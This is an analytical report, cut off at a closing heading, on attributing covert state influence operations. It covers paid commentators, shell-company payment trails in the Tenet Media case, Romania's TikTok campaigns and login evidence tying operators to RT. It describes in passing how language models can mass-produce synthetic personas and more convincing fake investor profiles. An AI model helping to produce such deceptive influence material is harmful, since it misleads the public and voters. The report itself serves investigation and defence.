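# Tracing covert state influence through paid commentators and AI-generated content

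## What attribution has to prove

An influence operation is a planned effort by one state to shape public opinion in another. Some are open, as when a government broadcasts abroad under its own name. In covert ones, the state hides behind a media company, a marketing firm, a politician, a commentator with a following, or an invented person. Leaked documents point to a yearly budget of hundreds of millions of dollars for Russia's digital influence work, according to research cited in *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI models will help produce material for influence operations.

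Attribution is a reasoned judgement, with a stated level of confidence, about who is behind an influence operation. It differs from fact-checking because a covertly sponsored article can be accurate, and people can publish false claims they sincerely believe. Attribution often fails. The European Union's diplomatic service could not attribute 65% of the information manipulation it had detected (cited in Ben-Am and Michlin-Shapir, 2026, *The Influence-Cybercrime Nexus*).

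### From the state to the audience

The principal is the state or state body on whose behalf the operation runs. Anyone between the principal and the audience is an intermediary, knowingly or not. Some intermediaries are contractors, firms that run influence operations for paying clients. Others are shell companies, which do little or no real business and are used to hide where money comes from. A paid commentator is a real person with a real audience who takes money, directly or through others, to publish.

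Doppelganger, a Russian operation active since at least 2022, had most of these parts. In an affidavit (US Department of Justice, 2024), an FBI agent said the Russian Presidential Administration was at the top of the operation. Two Moscow firms, the Social Design Agency and Structura, worked under it and built copies of news sites such as The Washington Post's. Fake social media profiles, posing as Americans or other non-Russians, then posted links to the copies, so readers saw what looked like a fellow citizen recommending a newspaper article.

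Ben-Am and Michlin-Shapir describe this arrangement as a market. Ministries and intelligence services set the aims, contractors turn them into content, and criminal suppliers rent out the servers, payment channels and phone numbers that both depend on. A client who loses one supplier can buy from another. This market gives the state deniability and weakens some of the evidence, because two websites on the same rented server may have only their supplier in common.

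### Four claims in one accusation

To say that a commentator "works for" a foreign state is to make four claims at once:

- somebody paid for the speech;
- the money came from a state;
- the state directed the content;
- the speaker knew who was behind it.

Romania's 2024 presidential election shows that evidence of paid influencers does not prove that a state paid them. About 130 TikTok accounts used a set script and shared hashtags to post videos about the qualities a president should have. Most did not mark the videos as advertising, according to a document declassified by the country's Supreme Council of National Defence (CSAT). The videos helped Călin Georgescu, a little-known ultranationalist who won the first round. According to the Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia's Digital Trace in Romania's Political Crisis*, Romanian officials recorded in the declassified files that one account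 had paid influencers $381,000, and raised the possibility of a "state actor" without directly accusing Russia.

Then the investigative outlet Snoop.ro reported that the centre-right National Liberal Party had paid for the hashtag campaign (Kroet, 2024, *Romanian centre-right party's TikTok campaign used for far-right win*). The party's agency denied promoting Georgescu and said that its hashtag had changed on the influencer platform FameUp without its involvement (Spotmedia, *The company that carried out PNL's TikTok campaigns denies promoting Călin Georgescu*). Prosecutors later charged a private sponsor, Bogdan Peșchir, with 265 counts of voter bribery worth $879,000, VSquare reported. The payers in these accounts are a Romanian party and a private backer. A foreign state could still have steered or exploited the campaign, but the payments alone do not show that it did.

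State direction has to be proved separately from funding, because a state may fund a commentator who already holds views it likes and never send an instruction. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) adapts a scale of state responsibility that Jason Healey devised for cyberattacks. On this scale, a state may merely encourage an operation, shape it through informal contacts, coordinate it with covert help, order it through proxies, or run it with its own staff. The paper's checklist for placing a case on the scale lists a direct financial connection separately from direct command and control.

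For Doppelganger, the FBI had evidence that the state directed the campaign. Ilya Gambashidze, the founder of the Social Design Agency, kept notes relating to at least 20 meetings of the Presidential Administration. He recorded how Sergei Kiriyenko, its first deputy chief of staff, responded to proposed propaganda themes, in one case with "the right thing to do". Notes like these tie a contractor to the state, but they don't establish whether a particular commentator further down took instructions or money.

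Speakers vary in how much they know about who is behind their work. US prosecutors say that a covert Russian operation duped the well-known commentators who made videos for Tenet Media, an American company, as PBS News reported in *Well-known right-wing influencers duped to work for covert Russian operation* (2024). In other cases, speakers know they are being paid but are wrong about who is paying them. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, set up such a case in October 2026. It invented a consulting firm, R&H Strategies, and emailed 60 American political influencers an offer of up to $2,000 for a one-minute TikTok video backing a congressional candidate, on the condition that they hide the payment. Twenty-one expressed interest and five declined, according to Political Wire's *Political Influencers Caught in Sting* (2026).

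NewsGuard's headline in *Pay to Say* (2026) was that 35% of the influencers "agree", which counts all 21 who showed interest. Only nine, or their representatives, explicitly confirmed that they would conceal the money, according to Tech Times UK's *Twenty-one TikTok Influencers Showed Interest in Offers to Hide Political Ad Payments* (2026). Still, those nine agreed to secrecy for a client that did not exist. The test concerned domestic candidates and ended before anyone published a video, so it does not show how many commentators take foreign money. But it suggests that a sponsor with a plausible front company would not need to tell the commentators it pays much.

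The US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires agents of foreign principals to register and label their material, and it has its own test for who counts as an agent.

### Why a real commentator is harder to expose than a fake account

Whoever runs a fake account has to invent a person, and an investigator can check each invented detail. Doppelganger's operators leased web domains under four false identities. The FBI found that the great majority of logins to the registrars fell roughly within Moscow business hours, and that the payments followed a similar cryptocurrency pattern. Social media companies also have a rule against coordinated inauthentic behaviour, under which they remove accounts that act together while misleading others about who runs them.

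A paid commentator offers little of this evidence. The name and face are real, the followers chose to follow, and the logins come from where the commentator lives. Often the commentator sincerely held the same opinions before being paid. The only deception may be a failure to disclose the payment, and many people with no connection to a foreign state also fail to disclose payments. Schiffrin (2026), in *Bodega cats, voting rights, and freezing the rent*, found that New York City's payments to influencers through marketing agencies are not transparent, and that the resulting videos disclose them inconsistently. Those videos were lawful public information about subjects such as voting and health care.

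Investigators also cannot start from the opinions expressed. Pamment and Smith (2022), in *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, point out that joining a public debate is not illegal and that operations usually exploit grievances people already have. They cite a group that an adversary created to inspire a demonstration. Hundreds of genuine people had signed up to go before Facebook removed the group in 2018.

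Some readers of the Doppelganger affidavit made this error. The Social Design Agency kept a list of more than 2,800 "influencers" in 81 countries, including politicians, journalists, professors and comedians, and another of over 1,900 "anti-influencers" whose posts it considered hostile to Russian aims. People on social media assumed that the agency was paying everyone on the longer list. *Doppelgänger Debunking*, a post on the blog emptywheel, objected that the FBI had described only monitoring. A firm that sells influence has reason to track prominent voices on every side, so being on its list is very weak evidence of being paid by it.

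Generative AI reduces the work of running fake accounts. A large language model is a program, trained on huge amounts of text, that writes fluently on request in many languages. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) notes that operators can use one to produce many stylistic variations of a single narrative. A synthetic persona is an invented person whose face, biography or posts come from generative AI. It is still a fake account, but it has better prose and a photograph that no search engine will match to somebody else.

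*The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, Brookings Institution, 2020) is the usual measure of how far an operation has spread. A Category One operation stays in one community on one platform. In Category Two it reaches several communities on one platform or one community on several platforms, and in Category Three it reaches several communities on several platforms. Mainstream media amplify it in Category Four, and celebrities, political candidates or similar figures do so in Category Five. An operation is in Category Six if it triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or if it includes a call for violence. Operations that use fake accounts usually have to build up from Category One, but one that hires somebody famous may reach Category Five with its first post.

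The scale measures only spread, so a high category is not evidence of a sponsor. It also suits operations meant to go viral better than those meant to cultivate a small audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* illustrates this weakness with a commercial service that the AI company Anthropic exposed in April 2025. The service used Anthropic's model Claude to run fake personas for clients and did not aim for wide exposure.

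### Kinds of evidence and who can see them

Pamment and Smith sort evidence by type and by who holds it. Technical evidence is the digital traces an operation leaves. Behavioural evidence is how its accounts act, and contextual evidence is what its messages contain, when they appear and whom they help. Each type may be public, held privately by a company, or classified. Their framework also includes a legal and ethical assessment, which affects whether to publish an attribution and how to word it.

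The authors place economic ties under technical evidence. With paid commentators, who leave so few technical traces, money deserves a row to itself:

| Evidence | Public | Held by companies | Classified, or obtained by warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Domain registrations, visible IP addresses | Account creation data, login addresses, linked emails | Intercepted signals, platform records |
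| Financial | Company registers, published contracts, blockchain ledgers | Payment and advertising accounts | Intelligence on money trails, bank and exchange records |
| Behavioural | Posting times, cross-posting, networks of followers | Activity in closed groups, attempts to evade platform controls | Intercepted communications, informants |
| Contextual | Narratives, language, political timing | Resemblance to operations the company removed earlier | Secret assessments of a state's aims |

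Two newer sources fit the same grid. Provider records are the prompts, outputs, files and account data that an AI company holds about its users, and outsiders see only what the company chooses or has to release. Provenance data is signed metadata or a watermark that records how someone made or edited a media file, and it can stay with the file when someone shares it publicly.

Attribution depends partly on who has access to the evidence. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 published reports on influence operations and found that only 19 made their own attribution. Another 26 repeated someone else's, ten added evidence to an outside attribution, and four named nobody. The most important technical and behavioural evidence came from the platforms, especially Twitter and Facebook, which did not release the technical data to independent researchers. Outside researchers were therefore often confirming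 a company's conclusion with different, weaker evidence than the company had used. Smith and colleagues note that platforms further restricted researchers' access to data in 2024 and 2025.

Those authors think financial evidence is often the strongest, because funding is harder to disguise than content or behaviour. It is also the hardest to get, because banks, payment firms and advertising platforms hold most of it and release it only when legally compelled. Anyone can collect contextual evidence, but it misleads easily. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023), which adapts Pamment and Smith's framework, warns that several countries often share the same priorities and that some run "false flag" operations designed to look like another country's work.

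### Confidence levels

No single indicator settles most cases. Analysts combine several and state how sure they are, a practice that *Attributing Endless Mayfly*, a case study written for journalists, recommends because the evidence is usually incomplete and sometimes planted. Microsoft uses three grades, which it takes from American intelligence practice:

- High confidence means good information, or a question that allows a solid judgement, and the judgement may still be wrong.
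- Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible but lacks quality or corroboration.
- Low confidence means that the information is questionable, or too fragmentary to support firm conclusions.

In their comparison of scales, Smith and colleagues match these grades to scores out of 100, with 40 to 59 as moderate confidence, 60 to 79 as high, and anything above that as very high. This is convenient, but it confuses the probability of a claim with the quality of the evidence behind it. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and anyone who has examined the coin can say so with high confidence. An anonymous tip might make a payment look 80% likely and still justify only low confidence, since one more document could overturn that estimate.

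The same authors advise giving a range where confidence differs within a case, such as high confidence for a government's official account and low confidence for the anonymous accounts that repeat it. The same applies to the four claims. An investigator might have high confidence that a payment was made, moderate confidence that a state supplied it and almost none about what the speaker knew. Expressions such as "Kremlin-backed" hide these differences. Pamment and Smith complain that writers seldom define such expressions, so a reader cannot tell whether the Kremlin paid, gave orders or simply approved.

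### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a judgement. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 commentators in some country favour a foreign state's position, and that 10 of them take covert payment for it. If one of these commentators is picked at random, the probability of payment is 0.5%, or odds of 10 to 1,990, which simplify to 1 to 199.

The rule in its simplest form is:

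new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the number of times likelier the evidence is if the commentator is paid than if not.

Suppose 6 of 10 paid commentators published a narrative matching one the state was promoting, and so did 398 of the 1,990 others. Such a match is three times as common among paid commentators, but the odds that a commentator with a match is paid are only 3 to 199, or about 1.5%. An investigator who accused everyone with a match would accuse 404 people and be wrong about 398 of them.

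Now suppose that bank records show wires from shell companies unrelated to the commentator's business, and that such wires are 500 times as likely for paid commentators as for unpaid ones. The odds that the commentator is paid rise to 1,500 to 199, a probability of about 88%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the wires, which on their own would give a probability of 72%.

The result also depends on the starting figure, which nobody knows in real cases. The same two pieces of evidence would give a probability of 43% if there were one paid commentator among the 2,000 instead of ten, and 99% if there were a hundred.

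We can multiply 3 by 500 only if the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the commentator is paid. Among the unpaid, those who run the matching narrative must be no likelier than the rest to receive odd wires, and the same must hold among the paid. This condition fails if, for example, commentators who consult for firms in the foreign country receive money from obscure companies there and also pick up the local view of events. If everyone who gets such wires would have run the narrative anyway, the match adds no evidence beyond the wires, and the probability stays at 72%.

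Weak evidence is more misleading when it is counted more than once. If five matching narratives are each treated as independent evidence that triples the odds, together they multiply the odds by 243 and raise the probability from 0.5% to 55%. But if the commentator took all five from one foreign newspaper, they amount to little more than one match, and the probability should still be close to 1.5%.

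Even if the 88% is sound, it is only the probability that somebody paid the commentator. Suppose, again for illustration, that 70% of such payments come from a state, that a state which pays also directs the content in 60% of cases, and that half of the commentators paid and directed by a state know it. The probability falls to 62% that a state paid, 37% that it also directed the content, and about 19% that all four claims are true, so a headline saying the commentator knowingly worked under a state's direction would be wrong about four times in five.

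## Tracing payments through shell companies

In the worked example, a few unusual wire transfers were much stronger evidence that someone had paid a commentator than a shared opinion was. To find such transfers, investigators need bank records, and then the documents that should explain the payments.

### How investigators rebuild a trail

A bank wire leaves a record at every bank it passes through. The record normally gives the names on the two accounts, the amount, the date and a short note on what the payment is for. A dollar payment from abroad usually also goes through a correspondent bank, an American bank where the foreign bank keeps an account for moving dollars.

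Investigators tend to work backwards from the account that received the money, because their own courts have jurisdiction over it. They list the deposits and look for a contract or invoice to match each one. If the sender, the amount or the stated purpose doesn't fit, they look up the sender in its country's company register. If the sender is a shell company, they have to find out who paid it, which means starting again at a bank in another country.

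The legal power investigators need depends on which records they want. American prosecutors get much of their evidence through a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring charges and can order people to hand over documents.

| Record | What it adds | How US investigators get it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts at a US bank | Senders, amounts, notes, where the money went next | Grand jury subpoena, without a warrant |
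| Correspondent bank's records | The foreign bank behind each wire | Grand jury subpoena |
| Contracts and invoices | Who was supposed to pay, and for what | Subpoena to whoever holds them |
| Emails and chat messages | Who approved a payment, and what the parties said about it | Search warrant from a judge |
| Company registers | Address, founding date, directors, sometimes owners | Open to anyone, but the United Arab Emirates and Mauritius do not publish owners' names |
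| Accounts at a foreign bank | Who funded the shell company | Treaty request to the other government or, since 2021, a subpoena to a foreign bank with a US correspondent account |

Journalists and academics can search company registers, but otherwise depend on leaks, court filings and willing sources. Political advertising is a partial exception because Meta publishes data on it. *The inauthentic network industry on TikTok* (2025), by the European Platform for Democratic Elections, a network of election monitors, describes how this data exposed unclaimed Facebook pages that had spent over €100,000 on illegal negative campaigning. TikTok offered no comparable data on which posts were paid for.

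### Tenet Media and its investor

The most detailed public trace of payments to commentators is in a 2024 U.S. Department of Justice indictment, *United States of America v. Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva*. It charges two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, with conspiring to violate FARA and to launder money. Its contents are allegations, and both defendants were at large when the department announced the charges in *Two RT Employees Indicted for Covertly Funding and Directing U.S. Company*.

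The indictment does not name the American company that received the money, but reporters used public records to identify it as Tenet Media on the day the indictment appeared. CBS News' *U.S. says Russia funded media company that paid right-wing influencers millions* reported that Tenet's website described the company in the words prosecutors quoted, a "network of heterodox commentators", and that Tennessee's company register gave the same incorporation date as the indictment, 19 January 2022. CBS identified the founders as a married couple, Lauren Chen and Liam Donovan, who are not charged in the indictment.

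One founder had already worked for RT under a written contract. Between March 2021 and February 2022, the founder's Canadian company billed RT's parent organisation for about 217 videos. About 209 of them appeared on the founder's YouTube channels, with no mention of RT. The same company later received the first payments for the new venture.

That venture began in December 2022, when the founder started working with a supposed investor called Eduard Grigoriann and three people who said they represented him. Prosecutors say none of the four existed and that, according to login records, one person was behind them all. The representatives asked the founder to find a presenter and offered $1–2 million a year for the right one.

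The founder approached two commentators with large YouTube followings. One wanted close to $5 million a year, and the other wanted $100,000 per weekly episode. The founder warned that it would be hard to cover these fees with advertising and sponsors. Six days later, a representative wrote that they would love to go ahead with both.

The first commentator's production company got a contract for four videos a week at $400,000 a month, plus a $100,000 signing bonus and a performance bonus. The second commentator's company got $100,000 a video. Both companies signed with Tenet, not with the investor, and Tenet paid them from an American bank account. Even someone with full access to their bank statements would have seen payments from a company in Tennessee.

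To check who was behind the money, the first commentator repeatedly asked for information about Grigoriann, the supposed investor, and eventually received a one-page profile of a banker with a career in Brussels and France. The American affiliate of the bank named in the profile has no record of employing him. The founder twice searched for the investor on Google, but investigators who later ran the same searches found nobody. There were other signs of fraud. One representative kept misspelling his employer's surname, and another signed an email with Grigoriann's name instead of his own. When the second commentator asked for a call to a mobile phone, the representatives insisted on WhatsApp or Zoom, which can hide a caller's location.

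A language model today would make few of these mistakes. It could write a better profile, keep the names consistent and give every shell company a plausible website. But it could not add Grigoriann to the bank's employment records, so a commentator who phoned the bank could still learn that it had no record of him.

The commentators say they were deceived, and the indictment supports this for the two whose recruitment it describes in detail. Tim Pool said that he and the others were victims if the allegations were true, and that he had full editorial control of his show. Benny Johnson said his lawyers had negotiated an ordinary deal with a media start-up. Michigan Public's *How Russian operatives covertly hired U.S. influencers to create viral videos* (2024) quotes Dave Rubin as writing that he "knew absolutely nothing" about the scheme.

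### Ten companies in six countries

Grigoriann's money came with a different company name at each stage:

| Date | Transaction | Company |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Draft contract to scout for influencers | A Hungarian company with no public website |
| February and March 2023 | $8,000 transfers to the founder's Canadian company | A Czech company whose website sold car parts and cybersecurity |
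| June 2023 | Signed service contract, and the invoices that followed | A British company with no website |
| October 2023 to August 2024 | Wires to Tenet | Three companies in Turkey, three in the Emirates and one in Mauritius |

From August 2023, the founders typically sent the British company two invoices a month, one for Tenet's expenses, including the commentators' pay, and one for their own fees. By June 2024, they had billed more than $9.3 million for expenses and more than $760,000 for their own fees.

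Tenet's account received about 30 wires from abroad, totalling roughly $9.7 million. None came from the British company that owed the money. The total is slightly less than the $10.1 million invoiced, partly because the founders asked for some of their fees to go to Canada and partly because the two totals cover slightly different months.

Messages in a private chat channel connect the bills sent to Britain with the payments from Istanbul, although nothing on paper does. One of the fictional representatives received the invoices in that channel and later confirmed that the money had gone out.

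A wire for $318,800, close to the average of about $323,000, arrived from Turkey on 1 March 2024 with a payment note describing a purchase of iPhones. Many of the other wires also had notes about electronics, although the invoices were for staff, commentators and commissions.

The wires made up nearly 90% of all deposits into the account between October 2023 and August 2024. Total deposits must therefore have been about $10.8 million or slightly more, with a little over $1.1 million, or about $100,000 a month, coming from other sources. That monthly amount would have paid for one episode from the second commentator. Over the same period, Tenet paid about $8.7 million to three commentators' production companies, nearly eight times its income from other sources.

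Tenet's audience was too small for advertising to replace the foreign money. Its videos had more than 16 million views on YouTube, so YouTube advertising would have had to bring in around $600 per thousand views, while channels usually earn a few dollars. Tenet also posted on other platforms, but they would have had to be extraordinarily lucrative to make a difference.

A business can lose money without state backing. New companies often rely on investment, and rich people sometimes pay for media they agree with. But this investor had heard before signing that he was unlikely to get the money back, and he then paid through a series of companies with no visible connection to him. Those facts make an ordinary commercial investment a poor explanation, but they would fit a private donor who wanted to stay hidden as well as a state.

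### What the banks could see

Tenet's own bank had the best view while the payments were still arriving. Without seeing a single contract, it could have noticed that:

- a company that made videos was receiving money for phones;
- almost all its income came from seven foreign companies in unrelated lines of business;
- the three Turkish senders gave the same address, an office building in Istanbul;
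- most of the money went on to a few production companies.

A quick search would have raised more doubts. Four of the seven senders had no website. One sender in the Emirates offered construction projects, yacht consultancy, textiles and jewellery. The company in Mauritius appeared to have two websites with almost the same address, one for agricultural products and one for digital marketing.

Most of these facts could have innocent explanations. Many firms share office buildings, and some small trading companies sell a wide range of goods. The payment notes are harder to explain, because they mentioned phones and the bank knew what its customer did. Even so, anyone who noticed this might have suspected tax fraud or ordinary money laundering before Russian propaganda.

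The most telling mismatch was that one company owed the money and seven others paid it, but the bank could have seen this only by asking for the contract and invoices. Other banks knew less about Tenet. A correspondent bank handles individual wires and has no reason to know what share of the recipient's income they represent. The senders' banks in Turkey, the Emirates and Mauritius were best placed to see who had funded the shells, but they would not have known about Tenet's other deposits.

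American banks must file confidential reports on suspicious transactions with the Treasury. The indictment does not mention any such report, so it is unclear whether a bank reported the wires or investigators found them another way.

All 30 wires cleared through a correspondent bank in Manhattan, which left a record in the United States. This also gave New York prosecutors a link to their own district in a case about a Tennessee company and two people in Moscow. The prosecutors list the wires among the acts that furthered the conspiracy.

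The clearing also matters for the money-laundering charge. The provision used here covers moving money into or out of the country to promote a crime, in this case a violation of FARA. On that theory, prosecutors do not have to show that the money came from a crime. The charge carries up to 20 years in prison, compared with five for the FARA conspiracy.

### The missing link to RT

The announcement of the charges states that RT sent the wires. The indictment traces the money back to the seven shell companies but does not show the payments from RT to those companies that would prove this.

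Prosecutors use messages and login records to identify who was behind the payments. For example, an RT employee had created the chat channel in which the founders submitted their invoices. This is good evidence, but of a different kind from a bank record. The money alone would justify high confidence that somebody abroad was secretly funding Tenet, but much less confidence about who it was. Access to the shell companies' bank records might reveal the funder, unless another layer of companies lay behind the shells.

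### A hundred dollars a post

Tenet was easy to trace partly because the large fees required contracts, invoices and a company account. A sponsor who wants only a single post can do without them.

In October 2024, an X account called AlphaFox78, with more than 650,000 followers, posted a staged video in which a supposed Haitian immigrant claimed he would vote at least twice for Kamala Harris in Georgia. *Video shows Haitians who claim they're voting for Harris* (Tuquero, 2024) found no voter registrations in the two counties concerned that matched the names and birth dates on the identity cards. Three US agencies, including the FBI, attributed the video to Russian influence actors.

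The American who ran the account told CNN that Simeon Boikov, a pro-Kremlin podcaster in Australia, had paid him $100 to post it. He said Boikov had paid him $100 about ten times before, at first for memes. In *A pro-Trump influencer says a Russian agent paid him $100*, Rosales and Murphy report that a second source confirmed several payments from Boikov. They also saw documents showing that Boikov was registered in Australia as a foreign agent for Russia and worked for Russian state media.

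The poster's admission is reasonable evidence that he was paid, since it was embarrassing and another person backed up part of his story. It is weaker evidence of the exact sum and of who ultimately supplied it. The article cites no bank record for the $100, Boikov did not respond to CNN, and the reporters could not establish his place in the network that made the video. The poster said he had not known that Boikov worked for Russian state media. His screenshots of the two men discussing whether the video was authentic were cropped.

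Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, told CBS News that the account had previously shared material from Storm-1516, a Russian group known for staged videos. But this could not prove that anyone was paying for the posts.

Eleven payments of $100 total $1,100, which is below the thresholds at which US rules at the time generally required banks ($5,000) and money transmitters ($2,000) to report suspicious activity. The average wire to Tenet would have paid for more than 3,200 posts at Boikov's rate.

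The posts were also cheap for the audience they reached. CNN's article gives two view counts for the fake video, more than half a million and more than 2.6 million. Even at the lower count, the cost was about 20 cents per thousand views. The comparison with Tenet is rough, because X counts views more loosely than YouTube does and a meme account doesn't hold viewers' attention as long as a weekly show. Still, a sponsor who only needs to launch a fake video has little reason to found a media company.

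The weakness of this method is that every payee is a potential witness, and in this case the payment trail came to light because one of them talked. Using synthetic personas instead of paid commentators removes both the payments and the witnesses.

### Cryptocurrency and TikTok gifts

Cryptocurrency lets a payer avoid banks, but most cryptocurrencies have a public ledger of every transfer, with the amount, the time and the two addresses involved. The ledger does not contain names, but investigators can sometimes get them from a seized phone or computer, or from an exchange, where customers swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money and usually have to prove their identity. A payer can make transfers harder to trace by using a mixing service, which pools many people's coins before paying them out again.

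Romanian prosecutors used cryptocurrency transfers in their case against Bogdan Peșchir, the businessman who backed Călin Georgescu on TikTok. They count six transfers to two people, worth $39,160 in total, in the last week of the campaign and the day after the vote, according to *Bogdan Peschir, financier of Calin Georgescu's TikTok campaign, indicted for bribing voters* (Pușcaș, 2026).

Peșchir allegedly sent most of the money in that case by a more ordinary route, as 868 TikTok gifts worth $251,065 to 105 users. A gift is a virtual item that a viewer buys during a live broadcast and the recipient can turn into cash. The gifts averaged only about $289, but they all went through one company's systems, so prosecutors could add them up. Boikov's payments were smaller still, and the public record does not show how he sent them.

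Prosecutors say the gifts disguised regular payments to influencers, and that Peșchir also rewarded viewers who declared their support for Georgescu. The gifts allegedly drew in five popular creators, who began promoting Georgescu heavily about two weeks before the first round. Mediafax's *L-ai plătit pe Makaveli?* (2026) reports that when someone asked Peșchir in a private conversation whether he had paid one of them, known as Makaveli, he boasted about checkmate on TikTok, a reply that is suggestive but doesn't confirm the payment.

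The sums have changed as the case has developed. Besides the earlier figures of $381,000 and $879,000, Buciu (2026) gave a figure of one million euros in a *Stenograme* headline about the prosecutors' arrest request. The October 2026 indictment covers 874 acts worth $290,225. This figure may be lower because it includes only benefits that prosecutors say were meant to win votes between 13 October and 27 November 2024.

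### Romania's other payment trail

The separate hashtag campaign reportedly traced to the National Liberal Party (PNL) paid its influencers through FameUp, a marketplace where companies hire people with modest followings. The Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs' *Information Note* gives the rate as 400 lei (about $85) per 20,000 followers.

The two trails are easy to confuse. A presentation by the European Digital Media Observatory, EDMO (2025), lists the $381,000 as FameUp payments, but the sum fits Peșchir's donations better. The influencers had roughly 8 million active followers between them, so at the rates in the ministry's note, one post from each would have cost about 160,000 lei, or $34,000. Reaching $381,000 would have taken eleven rounds of posts.

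The ministry suspected that the client on FameUp was fake, because it could no longer find the company. It also thought the campaign closely resembled "Brother next to Brother", a Russian campaign in Ukraine before the invasion that paid small influencers $17 per item to follow a script without knowing who the client was. Both campaigns had an innocuous stated purpose, and somebody later deleted the online traces of both.

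Georgescu had declared no campaign spending, and the electoral authority alerted the tax agency, ANAF, according to Romania Insider's *Romanian tax authorities investigating far-right politician Călin Georgescu and influencers* (2024). ANAF soon established that several influencers had been paid to promote him. Euronews (2024) reports that Snoop.ro's source for the PNL connection was someone at the agency, who called the discovery "a shock for everyone".

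If that account is right, the client was Kensington Communication, a real agency working for a Romanian party, and investigators had suspected the wrong payer because the campaign resembled a Russian operation. Hiring small influencers to read a script is a common marketing technique that both Russian and Romanian contractors can use.

Kensington confirms that it ran a campaign for PNL, but says its instructions were about opposing extremism and supporting Romania's place in the West. Spotmedia reported that Snoop compared those instructions with the videos and found that the influencers had followed them. The script never named Georgescu, but his name appeared in the comments, some of which the influencers wrote themselves. The ministry thought others came from fake accounts created for the purpose.

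Kensington said it would file a criminal complaint asking the authorities to investigate whether someone had hijacked or cloned the campaign. Nearly two years later, Buciu's article on the prosecutors' file also described a campaign for PNL's candidate, Nicolae Ciucă, that was diverted to help Georgescu. Investigators can use FameUp's payment records to identify the client who ordered the videos, but not whoever flooded the comments, unless that person also paid through FameUp.

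Some coverage claimed much more than the payments showed. Cenusa (2024) wrote in *Romanian liberals orchestrated Georgescu campaign funding, investigation reveals* that the tax inquiry had "exonerated the Kremlin". The inquiry had traced the funding of one campaign among several, and Russia could have run others that did not involve FameUp.

In September 2025, Romania's prosecutor general, Alex Florența, described a large Russian campaign to influence the country's 2024 presidential election, according to Romania Insider's *Romania's cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025). He called the former candidate Călin Georgescu "the beneficiary of Russia's hybrid war actions", which he said included cyberattacks, disinformation and aggressive promotion on social media. Marica's *Former presidential candidate Călin Georgescu sent to trial* (2025)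 reports that Florența was announcing that Georgescu would stand trial for complicity in an attempted coup. Florența officially attributed the campaign to Russia, but he did not identify a Russian source for the influencers' money.

Peșchir's trial may not identify one either. In December 2024, prosecutors began investigating both money laundering and voter bribery, but they later split off the bribery allegations, which are the ones he now faces. To prove them, prosecutors have to show what he gave and why, but not where he got the money.

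## Linking the payer to a state through accounts, messages and leaked files

The wire transfers to Tenet Media led only to shell companies, so prosecutors used login records, private messages and Google searches to link them to RT. Each type of evidence supports a different part of the accusation. A login record, for instance, can help identify who was using an account, but not whose orders that person was following.

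### The investor who was an hour early

Email and chat companies record the IP address, a number identifying an internet connection, from which each user signs in. According to the U.S. Department of Justice indictment, somebody signed in to the email accounts of Eduard Grigoriann, Tenet's supposed investor, and one of his representatives from the same IP address at around the same time. This happened about 39 times between November 2023 and July 2024. Prosecutors conclude that Grigoriann and his three representatives were the same person.

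The logins alone are poor evidence of that. A real financier and his assistant would share an office and produce 39 matching logins as easily as one. The logins also cover only two of the four characters. Prosecutors connect a third through a draft that one representative emailed to another, who pasted it into a new message to the founder, but real colleagues do this too. The main reason to reject the office explanation is the other evidence that Grigoriann did not exist. Even then, the records fit a small team working in one place about as well as a single person, and the indictment does not give the address's location or name anyone who used it.

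A mistake about the time suggests that Grigoriann, who supposedly lived in Paris, was somewhere else, but it is weaker evidence that he was in Moscow. He arranged a video call with a commentator for 5 p.m. Paris time on 2 June 2023, then announced that he was there at 3:58 p.m., which was 4:58 p.m. in Moscow. Two minutes later he searched Google for "time in Paris", then apologised and blamed his calendar. His clock was evidently an hour ahead of Paris. However, Kyiv, Helsinki, Bucharest and Istanbul, where three of the shell companies had their address, are also an hour ahead in June, and a Parisian just back from a trip might make the same mistake.

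### From Moscow logins to RT

Better evidence comes from Discord, the chat platform Tenet used. On 31 May 2023, the user "kostya_k" created the private server where the founders later sent their invoices. In December 2023 and January 2024, somebody signed in to the "kostya_k" account about 38 times from an IP address in Moscow. About ten logins to Kostiantyn Kalashnikov's personal Gmail account came from the same address. Kalashnikov had described himself as a deputy head of RT's digital media projects department and was on an internal RT mailing list for "leaders".

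He introduced the founders to "Helena Shudra", supposedly a member of his editing team, whom prosecutors identify as Elena Afanasyeva, an RT producer. The email address for Shudra's account was on a Russian domain and began "afalena1997", which combines the start of Afanasyeva's surname, a form of her first name and her birth year. Anyone who knew those details could have registered it, including someone who wanted to incriminate her. One Moscow IP address was used for about 173 logins to Shudra's account, 163 to that of another invented colleague, "Victoria Pesti", and 12 to Afanasyeva's personal Gmail. These logins would be much harder to fake, because an impostor would have needed both her internet connection and her password.

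A shared IP address can still be misleading, because many people may use the same one through an office network, an internet provider or a virtual private network (VPN). Prosecutors do not say whose network this address belonged to. If it was RT's newsroom network, the match would be weaker evidence against Afanasyeva personally but stronger evidence of RT's involvement.

No internal RT order to fund Tenet appears in the indictment, so RT's responsibility is an inference, though a well-supported one. Kalashnikov and Afanasyeva, both RT employees, might have left the same logins if they were moonlighting as video editors for a private client. That would fit what one of Grigoriann's representatives told the founder in April 2023, that a "Russian firm" would handle marketing. But an outside editor would not normally set up the investor's private channel two months before starting work, then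 follow discussions there about hiring, contracts and pay. RT's editor-in-chief also boasted on Russian television in February 2024 of "an entire empire of covert projects" working on public opinion.

The link between RT and the Russian state is the easiest to establish. RT depends on state funding, and its editor-in-chief has acknowledged that it must therefore carry out tasks the state sets. According to *The Bear Necessities*, Google's survey of pro-Russian influence activity (Sadowski and Wahlstrom, 2026), US sanctions in late 2024 indicated that RT also ran covert operations for Russian intelligence services.

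### What the founders knew

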